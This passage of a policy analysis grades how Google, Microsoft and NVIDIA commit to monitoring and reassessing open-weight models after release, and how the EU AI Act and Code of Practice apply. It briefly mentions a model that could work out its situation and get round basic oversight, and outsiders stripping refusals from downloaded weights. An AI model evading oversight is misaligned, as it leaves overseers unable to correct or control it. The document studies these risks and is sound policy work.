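If a future Gemma model fell under the framework, most of Google's duties would depend on whether the model had reached one of two kinds of threshold. At a critical capability level, a model without mitigations could add to the risk of severe harm, such as a major biological or cyber attack. A tracked capability level is a lower threshold, where the risk is of "significant but not severe" harm.

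Google's main clause on what happens after release applies to models that have reached either kind. Its risk assessments and mitigations "may be updated as a result of post-market monitoring", which includes information about incidents. The clause gets two points, for the evidence and the action, but "may" allows Google to leave an assessment unchanged even after learning of a serious incident. Google does promise that if it makes a material change to a safety case (its written argument that a severe risk is acceptable), "the appropriate governance function" will review it.

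Google never identifies that function. The framework's one-paragraph governance chapter mentions no job title or committee. As a result, none of Google's clauses gets the point for specifying who acts, while Meta and OpenAI both name an officer or a group in several of theirs. An outside critique, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the chapter "thin" and objects to how much the framework relies on internal judgment.

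Google makes a firmer commitment about new versions. It tests a frontier model for dangerous capabilities before the model's first release outside the company. It repeats the tests on a later version if that version has meaningful new abilities that Google believes could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. This commitment earns three points, for the evidence, the trigger and the action.

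CellGemma, the Gemma 4 model for predicting drug responses, shows how the rule might work. Razzaq reported that it beat its baseline on 32 splits of the test data. If Gemma 4 were a frontier model, Google would have to decide whether this new ability in biology called for another assessment. Google might well decide that it didn't, since predicting a drug's effect is very different from making a weapon.

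If an outsider made a similar change, Google wouldn't have to decide anything, because its duty to test, like OpenAI's, covers only versions it deploys itself. The duty is limited in this way even though Google's glossary treats all versions from one original training run as the same model, which seems to include outsiders' derivatives.

The one reassessment that Google says it "will" repeat covers misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer doesn't want. If a model becomes able to work out details of its situation and get round basic oversight, Google will carry out "periodic" assessments of that risk. The clause gets two points, and would get a third if Google replaced "periodic" with a number of months.

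Google also writes that it "aims" to share information with governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". That clause also scores two points, for the trigger and the action. It could matter a good deal for open-weight models, because the risk from a dangerous model becomes unmitigated as soon as somebody removes its refusals. Google would still have to make the assessment itself, and it doesn't promise to warn the public.

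### Could Google publish the weights of a dangerous model?

In its framework, Google recommends a level of security for the weights of any model at a critical threshold, to prevent theft. But it can accept less security if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". Google acknowledges in the same document that releasing weights may let people remove every safeguard and give attackers the dangerous capabilities.

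Before an outside release, Google must also find that its deployment mitigations have made the remaining risk acceptable. Its examples of mitigations are safety training, monitoring, action against accounts, jailbreak patching, identity checks and rewards for people who find flaws. As with OpenAI's safeguards, most of these work only on a model that the company runs itself, so the condition should be hard to meet with open weights.

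Another clause could make it easier for Google to approve an open release. Google may consider what other public models can do, and if they are just as capable and have few safeguards, it reasons that its own release adds little risk. OpenAI has a similar clause, with the same risk that companies will use each release to justify the next. But like OpenAI, Google keeps the thresholds themselves from shifting, which it does by comparing a model's help to attackers with a world "without generative AI".

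### How Google justifies releasing Gemma 4

The technical report contains a short general argument for release. The team writes that openness spreads the benefits of AI, but that Google must continuously weigh it against the risk of malicious use. Google will share its models "only when confident that the benefits significantly outweigh foreseeable risks". The team doesn't explain how it weighed benefits against risks for Gemma 4, or discuss the fact that nobody can recall the weights after release. The report came out three months after the weights, so outsiders couldn't question the reasoning before release.

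Google could have made the stronger argument that an attacker already had better models to choose from. The report includes a leaderboard from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which is which. On 19 June 2026, it showed seven open-weight models ahead of the largest Gemma 4 model. Google uses the leaderboard to show how well Gemma does for its size.

That argument would be limited because people on Arena vote for the answers they like, which is a poor measure of danger. The top open model also has 744 billion parameters, while a compressed copy of Gemma 4's largest model needs about 19 gigabytes of memory for its weights, so many more people can run Gemma at home. Google would need to show that giving those people in particular access to Gemma adds little risk, and tests like OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning study would be the natural way to do it.

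### Will Google learn from one Gemma before it releases the next?

The Gemma Team writes that its approach builds on earlier models, and that releasing Gemma 4 required "an understanding of how models are deployed in the wild". Google has apparently learned something from the use of older Gemma models, but it doesn't say what, or whether any of it changed Gemma 4.

Google's promises about the future are no more definite. In a general account of its approach to AI, Google (2025) wrote that monitoring after launch enables "continuous improvement". In the framework, Google says it "strives" to learn from such monitoring. It also says that before deploying a model that has reached a threshold, it could consider past misuse, among other things, and that likely misuse would require stronger mitigations. This clause is the nearest Google comes to letting one model's record affect the next release.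 It gets two points, one for specifying the evidence and one for specifying the trigger, a planned deployment.

The promise to review the framework has the highest score, four. Google says it will review the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework, or its compliance with it, has been materially undermined. The review will draw on sources such as evaluation results and Google's record of compliance. The next one is due by 17 April 2027, though each of the last three editions appeared within nine months of the one before. Google promises only to carry out the review. It "may" then change the text, and it doesn't have to publish what the review found.

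In the table, TR stands for the technical report and FSF for the Frontier Safety Framework.

| Clause | Source | Kind | Reach | Verb | Points earned | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor downstream use | TR | Watching | Downloaded copies | "Remain committed to" | None | 0 |
| Provide ways to report misuse | Model card | Watching | Downloaded copies | Present tense | What is watched | 1 |
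| Learn from post-market monitoring | FSF | Watching | Unclear | "Strive to" | What is watched | 1 |
| Weigh openness against malicious use | TR | Reassessment | Unclear | "Must" | None | 0 |
| Check models that are not frontier models | FSF | Reassessment | Unclear | "May" | What is watched, action | 2 |
| Test a substantially changed version | FSF | Reassessment | Unclear | Present tense | What is watched, trigger, action | 3 |
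| Update risk assessments after incidents | FSF | Reassessment | Unclear | "May" | What is watched, action | 2 |
| Reassess misalignment risk periodically | FSF | Reassessment | Unclear | "Will" | Trigger, action | 2 |
| Share models only if benefits outweigh risks | TR | Later-release | Unclear | "Will" | Trigger, action | 2 |
| Consider past misuse before deployment | FSF | Later-release | Unclear | "Could" | What is watched, trigger | 2 |
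| Review the framework every year | FSF | Later-release | Unclear | "Will" | What is watched, trigger, action, deadline | 4 |

No clause in the table earns the point for a public record. Google could easily add such a record, because it already publishes a card for every Gemma model and can edit the cards at any time. A dated line such as "We have received no reports of serious misuse since July" would give outsiders a claim to check.

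## What do Microsoft and Nvidia promise?

Microsoft promises to retest its most capable models at least every six months, a firmer testing schedule than Meta, OpenAI or Google offers. However, its small open-weight models almost certainly fall outside that promise. NVIDIA's risk process covers products of every size, and the company lists steps it could take after misuse, up to removing a model from the market. Most of those steps would work only on copies NVIDIA controls.

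### How Microsoft assesses a model

Microsoft published the first version of its *Frontier Governance Framework* in February 2025, before OpenAI used the same name for one of its documents. Microsoft uses the current version, from February 2026, to track five dangerous capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; hacking; advanced autonomy; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It has not yet set risk levels for the last two.

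The assessment has two stages. In the first, the "leading indicator assessment", Microsoft runs general benchmarks of skills such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. It does this during and after pretraining, after post-training and before deployment. A model that shows frontier capabilities goes on to a "deeper capability assessment", in which Microsoft tries to draw out dangerous abilities by fine-tuning the model or giving it better tools. Microsoft then rates each capability low, medium, high or critical. It can deploy a "high" or "critical" model only after mitigations have brought the rating down to medium or below. Microsoft's Executive Officers or their delegates make the final decision.

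Microsoft will repeat the first stage "at least every six months" to take account of progress in fine-tuning and tools. It doesn't limit this duty to unreleased models, so the clause most naturally means that testing continues after deployment. Repeated testing suits open-weight models because better fine-tuning and tools can make even an old model more dangerous. The clause scores four points, for the evidence, the trigger, the action and the deadline. Microsoft doesn't say which team will run the tests. It promises to share evaluations publicly, but that promise appears in a passage about the decision to deploy, and Microsoft doesn't commit to publishing the six-monthly results.

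The first stage could also miss the most worrying changes. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss for biology and hacking, it was looking for skills that a test of spatial reasoning or long documents wouldn't measure. Microsoft says it intends to move towards direct tests of dangerous capabilities as evaluation methods improve. It also uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70 per cent, so the set of tests will change as AI advances, and an old model's results will become harder to compare from one year to the next.

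Microsoft has no fixed interval for repeating the deeper assessment. It will repeat it after "material changes to the deployed model's risk profile", such as "the ability to fine-tune the model". Publishing weights gives everyone that ability, so Microsoft would have to reassess a closed model covered by its framework before or after releasing the weights. Its plan to let business customers adapt MAI models inside Azure would also require reassessment, if the framework covers those models.

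Another example is "significant fine-tuning that might affect tracked high-risk capabilities". Microsoft doesn't specify whose fine-tuning it means. If fine-tuning by outsiders counts, a dangerous derivative on Hugging Face could oblige Microsoft to reassess the original model, a commitment neither OpenAI nor Google makes. The clause doesn't cover outsiders' derivatives if only Microsoft's own fine-tuning counts. On either reading, the clause scores three points, for the evidence, the trigger and the action. Microsoft records in its change log that it adjusted how often it repeats this assessment, but doesn't give the previous interval.

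### Do small open models fall below the threshold?

Microsoft runs the first-stage tests on models that are subject to the frontier rules in laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's and New York's frontier AI laws. Aion Instruct and Phi-4-mini almost certainly fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. By the rule of thumb used for Meta's models, Microsoft would have had to train Aion Instruct on about 725 trillion tokens to reach it, and Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, on roughly 440 trillion. Both figures are far above what developers usually report.

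Microsoft also tests any model that it fine-tunes with more than a third of the computing power used for the base model. Read literally, this rule could cover a small model that Microsoft had retrained heavily, but a footnote refers to "frontier models", which suggests that Microsoft means only large ones. The rule covers only fine-tuning by Microsoft. Even if it covered outsiders, they could usually remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to trigger a test.

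Microsoft's general governance programme covers every model it develops, including smaller ones. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a central "pre-release" check, which is reasonable for a model that mainly summarises web pages. The six-month schedule is part of the frontier framework, so a developer couldn't rely on it to know whether Microsoft would ever retest Phi-4-mini.

Aion Instruct and Phi-4-mini both use the MIT licence, which requires anyone who passes on copies to keep the copyright and licence notices. The licence has no safety terms, so Microsoft can't use it to act against somebody who removes a model's refusals.

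### What Microsoft would do about misuse

Microsoft includes its response clause, "Monitoring, response, and remediation", in a list of example mitigations. The clause covers abuse monitoring "in line with Microsoft's Product Terms", which are the conditions for customers of its products and services. That part is labelled "own products only" and scores one point. Microsoft also provides channels for employees, customers and "external parties" to report concerns. Someone who found a dangerous derivative could presumably use them, but Microsoft doesn't promise to reply.

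The incident clause is stronger. If Microsoft or anyone else identifies a serious or critical incident that may threaten public safety or national security, Microsoft will investigate, apply mitigations and review its policies afterwards. It will also report to regulators and affected customers "as appropriate". The clause earns three points, for the evidence, the trigger and the action. An attack using a downloaded model could lead to an investigation. Fixing the problem would be harder, partly because Microsoft may not know who the affected users are.

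Microsoft promises that if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate, it will pause development and deployment until mitigation methods are good enough. For an open model, Microsoft could only stop distributing the weights and hold back the next version.

### Open weights as a yardstick

Microsoft's framework mentions open-weight models only once. When Microsoft judges how much a model adds to existing risks, it considers what people can already do with "currently available open-weights models". The framework doesn't mention that Microsoft might release such models itself. Microsoft was familiar with the subject, having told the US government that widely available weights could encourage open innovation (Microsoft, 2024).

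As a result, each strong open model makes the next one look less dangerous, a problem that Meta removed from its own framework in April. Unlike Meta, OpenAI and Google, Microsoft doesn't set a fixed baseline to prevent this, although it treats the comparison as one factor among several.

Another passage would make it difficult to publish the weights of a dangerous model. For models rated "high" before mitigations, Microsoft's examples of security measures include encrypting the weights and restricting access to them. Microsoft couldn't do either if it published the weights. The only sentence that could allow an exception says Microsoft will tailor security to how it makes a model available. So the framework may limit Microsoft's open releases quite strictly, though readers have to infer this from rules about theft.

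### How NVIDIA sorts its models

*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) sets out NVIDIA's process, in effect since August 2025. It states that frontier models "are not currently under development at NVIDIA" and defines a frontier model as one that exceeds the most advanced models in existence, a definition much like the one in Meta's first framework.

NVIDIA has used the word "frontier" more freely since then. It advertised Nemotron 3 Ultra as having "frontier-level intelligence" and has announced a coalition of laboratories to "develop frontier open models". The coalition's first model will be the basis of Nemotron 4. According to Reuters' *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information, NVIDIA wants Nemotron 4 to challenge the best open models in the world. NVIDIA could still say that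 it isn't building a frontier model, because a model can beat every open rival without exceeding the best closed one. But a reader of the 2025 statement would be unlikely to expect a trillion-parameter model.

The definition matters less than it did for Meta because NVIDIA also applies its process to ordinary products. It first rates each product from 1 to 5 on intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest of the three scores becomes the model risk rating. A shop's stock-counting model might get a 1, while a model for detecting surgical instruments would get at least a 3.

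A general language model is harder to score. A Nemotron model could be described as "text generation", which gets a 2 for capability, or as having a "wide variety of undefined capabilities", which gets a 5. Engineers only have to document their test results at level 2, while a level 5 model should get a detailed assessment and approval from an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee.

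The scale for intended use also fits open weights poorly. A model with "no intended industry" gets the lowest mark, alongside retail and entertainment, although NVIDIA knows least about how people will use such a model. Rating autonomy has a similar problem, since weights do nothing by themselves and whoever downloads them can build them into an agent that acts without approval. NVIDIA can lower a rating from 5 to 4 by technically restricting a model to tested conditions, but a downloader could remove the restriction.

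### How the 64-point risk score works

In the detailed assessment, NVIDIA gives each hazard a score from 1 to 64. Simkin and colleagues define it as follows:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

| Part of the score | Possible values | The highest value means |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1, 2, 3, 4 | High probability |
| Duration | 0.5, 1, 2 | Permanent |
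| Speed of onset | 0.5, 1, 2 | Instantaneous |
| Detectability | 0.5, 1, 2 | A hidden fault |
| Predictability | 0.5, 1, 2 | Random |

Their example is a model that hostile prompts could cause to produce disinformation. Its hazard score falls from 49 to 5 after three controls are applied: blocking toxic prompts, limiting how fast people can send requests, and adding a hidden watermark to the output. They give only the totals, and no combination of the published values produces 49. The nearest possible score is 48, so the example may be a rough illustration or contain an error.

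One set of values that gives 48 is high frequency (4), intermittent duration (1), instantaneous onset (2), a hidden fault (2) and random occurrence (2), since 4 × (1 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 48. Suppose blocking prompts cuts the frequency to 1, the limit on requests slows the onset to 1, and the watermark makes the output easy to detect (0.5). The residual risk is then 1 × (1 + 1) × (0.5 + 2) = 5, which matches the published figure.

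Someone who downloads the model can avoid all three controls. The prompt filter is separate software that they can leave out, and the limit on requests applies only to NVIDIA's service. The program that generates the text usually adds the hidden watermark, and they can use a different program. Without these controls, the score returns to 48. A score of 5 would therefore be accurate for NVIDIA's own service but too low by a factor of nearly ten for the same model on a private machine.

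NVIDIA's formula also ignores how many people are affected, which matters for severe risks. It measures severity only by how long the harm lasts and how quickly it starts, so an epidemic that kills thousands could get the same severity rating as a permanently deleted file. The epidemic might even get a lower one because it spreads gradually. NVIDIA also doesn't specify a score above which it would withhold a model.

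NVIDIA reviews its assessments "periodically" and repeats them if, for example, somebody significantly modifies a component, operating conditions change, or a hazard is frequent or severe. The clause scores three points because it has a trigger and a definite action, and NVIDIA says it documents the results in public model cards. If the new rating is higher, stricter approval rules should apply before NVIDIA releases the latest version. Again, NVIDIA doesn't specify whether an outsider's modification counts.

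### Which responses would affect a downloaded copy?

Simkin and colleagues concede that there are "fewer opportunities to mitigate potential risks" once people can download a model, but they don't sort their responses by whether each would still work then. The table adds that distinction and grades each response on the same six points as the other clauses.

| Response | Effect on a downloaded copy | Score |
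|---|---|---|
| Reduce access when NVIDIA detects misuse | None | 2 |
| Return to an earlier version | None, unless the owner chooses to switch | 2 |
| Stop offering the model | Prevents new downloads from NVIDIA, but existing copies still work | 2 |
| Block unsafe requests and the users who send them | None, unless the owner installs the filter | 3 |
| Add new safeguards to NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's free filtering software | Helps owners who install the update | 1 |
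| Warn other developers through NVIDIA's security bulletin | Helps owners who read it and act | 2 |
| Remove the model from the market or delete it | Prevents new downloads from NVIDIA, but existing copies still work | 1 |

The highest-scoring response requires control of the model, because it is easy for a developer to be specific about its own servers. NVIDIA also uses weak wording throughout. For instance, it says that removal from the market, a last resort, "can be considered", so it could keep its word without ever removing anything.

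Removal would have some effect, because many people look for a model on the developer's own page and some hosts would probably remove their copies too. But Unsloth's *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF*, a converted copy of a recent Nemotron model, is on a different Hugging Face page, and NVIDIA could only ask Unsloth or Hugging Face to delete it.

Deletion could even do harm if NVIDIA took it literally and destroyed its own copy of the model. Attackers would still have their copies, but NVIDIA's staff would have to get the model from someone who had downloaded it before they could test a new attack on it. For an open model, NVIDIA should stop distributing the weights but keep its own copy.

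The security bulletin is the most useful response for open weights because it doesn't require NVIDIA to control the copies people have downloaded. A company running Nemotron on its own machines could read a warning and add a filter the same day. A criminal would ignore the warning or learn from it, so NVIDIA would have to be careful about how much detail it published.

### The licence term on disabling guardrails

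NVIDIA's Open Model License once included a term that ended the rights of anyone who bypassed or disabled a safety guardrail in the model. Under the April 2025 wording, those rights ended automatically, without a warning or a decision by NVIDIA.

NVIDIA relaxed the term in October 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025). A user now loses the licence only by disabling a guardrail "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". This exception is sensible, since a hospital may need to replace a filter that blocks ordinary medical questions. It also leaves more room for dispute, because NVIDIA doesn't define "substantially similar".

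NVIDIA's clause clearly covers downloaded copies and scores two points, for the trigger and the action. It scores one more than Meta's and Google's powers to end a licence because it takes effect automatically. But it ends only the legal right to use the model. Unlike Google in its terms for older Gemma models, NVIDIA doesn't claim a power to restrict use remotely, so it would have to go to court to stop an offender.

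NVIDIA would first have to find out about the breach. The October licence doesn't let it inspect users' systems and doesn't require users to report removing a guardrail. NVIDIA might notice a derivative published as "uncensored", or hear of one from a journalist or competitor, but it couldn't detect the same change on a private computer.

NVIDIA (2026) dropped the guardrail term in its Open Model Agreement of 2 April. The new licence is "irrevocable", and a user loses it only by suing somebody over patents or copyright in connection with the model or its output. The agreement also omits a provision in the October version that let NVIDIA update the terms to comply with the law and required users to accept the changes or stop using the model.

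The newest Nemotron models use a different licence again. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* (2026), a catalogue page, lists an OpenMDW 1.1 licence and a release date of 11 August 2026. The guardrail term in NVIDIA's October 2025 licence therefore doesn't bind people who download Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Google made a similar change when it moved Gemma to Apache 2.0 in the same week as NVIDIA's April agreement, so both companies' strictest terms apply to older models.

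### Who would tell NVIDIA about a problem?

Without logs, NVIDIA depends on other people's reports. Simkin and colleagues cite NVIDIA's page for reporting security vulnerabilities as part of its incident procedures. That page suits a researcher who has found a technical flaw, but a teacher who came across an abusive Nemotron chatbot might not think of it as a security vulnerability.

Users can also start public discussions in the community tab of the Hugging Face page for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. A recent copy of the page showed two. Unlike with a private form, anyone can read a complaint there and see whether NVIDIA has answered it. NVIDIA could make a much better promise by committing to answer safety reports there within, say, 14 days.

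NVIDIA is more specific than the other four developers about outside evidence. It keeps a list of possible hazards for its teams, compiled partly from four public collections of AI incidents and vulnerabilities, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor. Misuse of a downloaded model could well appear in one of these collections, but the clause gets only one point because NVIDIA doesn't say how often it checks them or what it would do if it found a Nemotron model there.

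### Advice for the businesses that use open models

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance on open-weight models. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) presented it as a shared list of risks, with tests and controls for businesses. According to *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026), the companies urge businesses to verify where a model came from before testing it and to add their own safety controls. Checking the origin is useful because someone could upload a tampered model under a familiar name.

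Like Google's advice on monitoring, this sets out what other people should do, so it isn't a post-release clause. The practical reason is also the same, which is that only the user's organisation can see the requests. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an analyst at a defence agency, working on a network with no outside connection. The analyst asks an open model to summarise reports on a chemical plant accident and then, supposedly for a training exercise, asks how to cause one.

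NVIDIA followed the guidance with a set of tools called Model Risk Bench on 1 December. According to IT之家's *助力AI管控* (2026), it combines common definitions of risks, tests for them, and further training to reduce them, after which the user retests the model. Cisco contributed tools including ones for tracing a model's origin and protecting personal information. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, is developing a monitor with NVIDIA to check a model's internal activity for harmful intent.

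These tools would make it easier for NVIDIA to keep a stronger promise. It already supports Garak, a free scanner that tries known attacks on a model, and volunteers keep adding new attacks. Simkin and colleagues write that such scans "can be repeated frequently", but they promise only that NVIDIA will use Garak before release. NVIDIA could run each new version of Garak on its older Nemotron models and add the results to their model cards. Outsiders could check those results on their own copies of the models.

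### Grades for both companies

The table leaves out the NVIDIA responses and licence term graded above.

| Clause | Company | Kind | Reach | Verb | Points earned | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the first-stage tests every six months | Microsoft | Reassessment | Unclear | "Will" | What is watched, trigger, action, deadline | 4 |
| Repeat the deeper assessment after a material change | Microsoft | Reassessment | Unclear | "Will" | What is watched, trigger, action | 3 |
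| Monitor abuse under the Product Terms | Microsoft | Watching | Own products only | Present tense | What is watched | 1 |
| Accept reports of concerns | Microsoft | Watching | Unclear | Present tense | What is watched | 1 |
| Study how well mitigations work in use | Microsoft | Watching | Unclear | "Progressing work" | None | 0 |
| Investigate serious incidents and review policies | Microsoft | Watching, later-release | Unclear | Present tense | What is watched, trigger, action | 3 |
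| Pause if a risk can't be mitigated | Microsoft | Later-release | Unclear | "Will" | Trigger, action | 2 |
| Discuss improvements to the framework every year | Microsoft | Later-release | Unclear | "Will" | Trigger, action, deadline | 3 |
| Publish material revisions within 30 days | Microsoft | Later-release | Unclear | "Will" | Who, trigger, action, deadline, public record | 5 |
| Repeat risk assessments after certain changes | NVIDIA | Reassessment | Unclear | Present tense | Trigger, action, public record | 3 |
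| Repeat Garak scans | NVIDIA | Reassessment | Unclear | "Can" | What is watched, action | 2 |
| Draw on public incident databases | NVIDIA | Watching | Unclear | Present tense | What is watched | 1 |
| Accept reports of vulnerabilities | NVIDIA | Watching | Unclear | Present tense | What is watched | 1 |
| Apply stricter approval if a rating rises | NVIDIA | Later-release | Unclear | "Should" | Who, trigger, action | 3 |
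| Review and update the risk framework | NVIDIA | Later-release | Unclear | "Will" | Action | 1 |

Microsoft gets the point for naming who acts on revisions because its Chief Responsible AI Officer must review them. Microsoft can hold the yearly discussion in private, so an outsider couldn't tell whether it had held the one due by February 2027. NVIDIA promises only "regular" reviews. By December 2026, its text had been in force for about 16 months and still included the sentence about frontier models.

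### Retesting needs one copy, restricting needs them all

A developer keeps an identical copy of any model it publishes, so it can fine-tune that copy, attack it with the latest methods and measure what it can do without anyone's permission. Microsoft could therefore keep its six-month promise as easily for an open model as for a closed one. Restricting access, as NVIDIA suggests, requires control of every copy, which a developer gives up when it releases the model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats it as a defining feature of the field that a company can open a closed model later but can't reverse an open release.

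Microsoft's promise would still work for open weights, but it set the threshold so high that its own open models don't reach it. NVIDIA's process covers its open models, though many of the responses it lists suit a company that runs the model for its users.

Testing a model after release can be useful even if the developer can't recall it. A bad result would give the developer grounds to warn the businesses running the model and to delay a stronger one built in the same way. The delay would at least keep the stronger model from anyone misusing the old one.

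Publishing the results is risky because attackers could learn from them which model has become good at hacking, and download it. Microsoft already says it will take care to leave out information that could create safety or security risks. A developer could publish the new rating and the test date but keep the method private. Skilled attackers can test the model themselves, so withholding the results would mostly keep them from less skilled attackers and from defenders.

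Retesting also takes staff time and computing power, and examining every small model twice a year would be wasteful. But NVIDIA will soon publish Nemotron 4, which is a good candidate for retesting. One team with one copy of the model could repeat the release-day tests six months later. NVIDIA hasn't promised to do that by any date.

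## Which laws and signed commitments can enforce these promises?

A company can rewrite its own safety framework, so its promises are much more reliable if somebody outside the company can enforce them. California's SB 53 does this most directly, by penalising large developers that don't follow their published frameworks. But it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and probably none of the open-weight models discussed here used that many. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold ten times lower and much larger fines, and it may already cover Muse Spark Open. The companies have also signed voluntary commitments, which carry no penalties.

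### What all five companies signed in Seoul

The UK and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first sixteen signatories, according to Digital Watch's *Leading tech companies commit to responsible development of AI* (2024). Longterm Wiki lists twenty signatories, including NVIDIA, which joined later.

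The signatories agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models "across the AI lifecycle", to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and to monitor how close a model is to crossing one. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they can't keep its risks below the thresholds. A model's lifecycle continues after release, so a company that never reassessed a powerful open model after releasing it would struggle to claim that it had kept its commitment to assess and monitor risk.

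The commitments don't specify any test, interval or deadline for the period after release. The one on securing weights covers only "unreleased" weights. No outside body checks compliance, and companies may withhold commercially sensitive details. But the commitments did get companies to write safety frameworks, which lawmakers have since been able to build on.

### The EU's AI Act and the limits of its open-source exemption

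The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines this as risk that comes from the most capable models and could affect the EU on a large scale. These providers must assess and mitigate risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*). They must also track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

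The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations. By the rule of thumb used earlier, Muse Spark Open would have passed that threshold after about 40 trillion tokens, which is within the range developers report. The largest Gemma 4 model would have needed about 54 trillion, so it is probably below the threshold, as gpt-oss is. Aion Instruct is far below it. NVIDIA's planned Nemotron 4 could exceed it, depending on how many of its trillion parameters are active at a time.

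Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, but Constantin points out that the exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. Muse Spark Open might not qualify in any case, because the Muse Model License has commercial terms that determine who has to pay Meta. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the Commission treats a licence that requires payment for commercial use as monetisation, which disqualifies a model.

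These rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, get access to models and order recalls (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta had revenue of about $200 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be around $6 billion. A recall order would have less effect, because it could only stop new downloads from Meta.

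### How the Code of Practice treats monitoring

The Act's duties are broad, so independent experts drafted a code that companies can sign to help show that they comply. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers only models with systemic risk. Signatories must carry out "appropriate post-market monitoring" of these models and use what they learn to decide whether their risk assessments still hold.

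The chapter lists eleven example methods. Eight of them would work for copies that people have downloaded.

| Method in the Code | Use for downloaded copies |
|---|---|
| Search software repositories, known malware, forums and social media | Good, and the likeliest way to find dangerous derivatives |
| User feedback, anonymous reporting channels and incident forms | Good, if people know where to report |
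| Bug bounties | Good, since anyone can attack their own copy |
| Community evaluations, and support for outside research | Good |
| Regular talks with people the model affects | Some |
| Collect information on breaches of use restrictions | Only if the licence restricts use |
| Log and analyse inputs and outputs | Little, since the developer has no logs |
| Monitor hidden reasoning | None, and the Code limits this method to closed models |

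Signatories only have to "take into account" these examples, so a company might try to satisfy the Code by monitoring its own chatbot. That would be hard to defend for an open model, because the Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing the risk.

A signatory must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the weights satisfies the first requirement but may not satisfy the second, because companies often keep a variant without refusal training to themselves, as Meta does with Muse Spark 1.1 Helpful. A signatory usually can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

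The Code has a serious gap for open weights because it doesn't settle whether monitoring must continue after a developer stops distributing a model that others still host. Under the Code, post-market monitoring lasts until "the retirement of the model from being made available on the market". A developer that deleted its download page could argue that its monitoring duty had ended, even though thousands of people still had the model. The Commission could answer that the model remains available as long as other sites host it.

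### When a signatory must reassess a model

Before release, a signatory must write a report for the AI Office that justifies the model's risk and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "would no longer hold". If one of those conditions occurs, the company should update the report. For an open model, a sensible condition would be that someone has published a cheap way to remove its refusals. Incidents, near misses and better testing methods can also require an update, which must be based on a full new risk assessment.

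A signatory must send the AI Office an update for its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities haven't changed, an exception that OpenAI copied into its governance framework. In both versions, it is unclear whether improvements made by outsiders count as a change.

The Code sets a stricter deadline than Meta's framework. The report is due by the day of release, although the AI Office can accept an interim version then and the full report up to 15 business days later. If Meta had signed the Code and released Muse Spark Open under it, the full report would have been due by about 5 November 2026. The public still might not have seen it, because signatories have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk.

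CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Code also leaves providers to decide how much risk is too much, though they must set their limits in advance and can't adjust them just before a release.

### Deadlines for serious incidents

Signatories must look for incidents themselves by reviewing sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell people who modify their models how to report a problem. None of the five developers has written a monitoring clause this demanding.

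The deadline for a first report depends on the harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

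The time runs from when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports should include the prompts that led to the harm. Developers of open models will rarely have these, but the Code requires information only "to the best of their knowledge".

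MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* records that the Commission has also published a standard form for these reports.

### Who signed the Code, and what Meta must still do

The list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 included Google, Microsoft and OpenAI but not NVIDIA. Meta had publicly refused to sign.

The Act still binds Meta. If Muse Spark Open has systemic risk, Meta must assess and mitigate that risk and report serious incidents "without undue delay". It must also convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate, and the Commission may ask more questions of a company that hasn't followed the Code. But Meta avoids the Code's fixed deadlines, and the Act's wording sets no number of days, so not having reported an incident by day six wouldn't clearly break the law.

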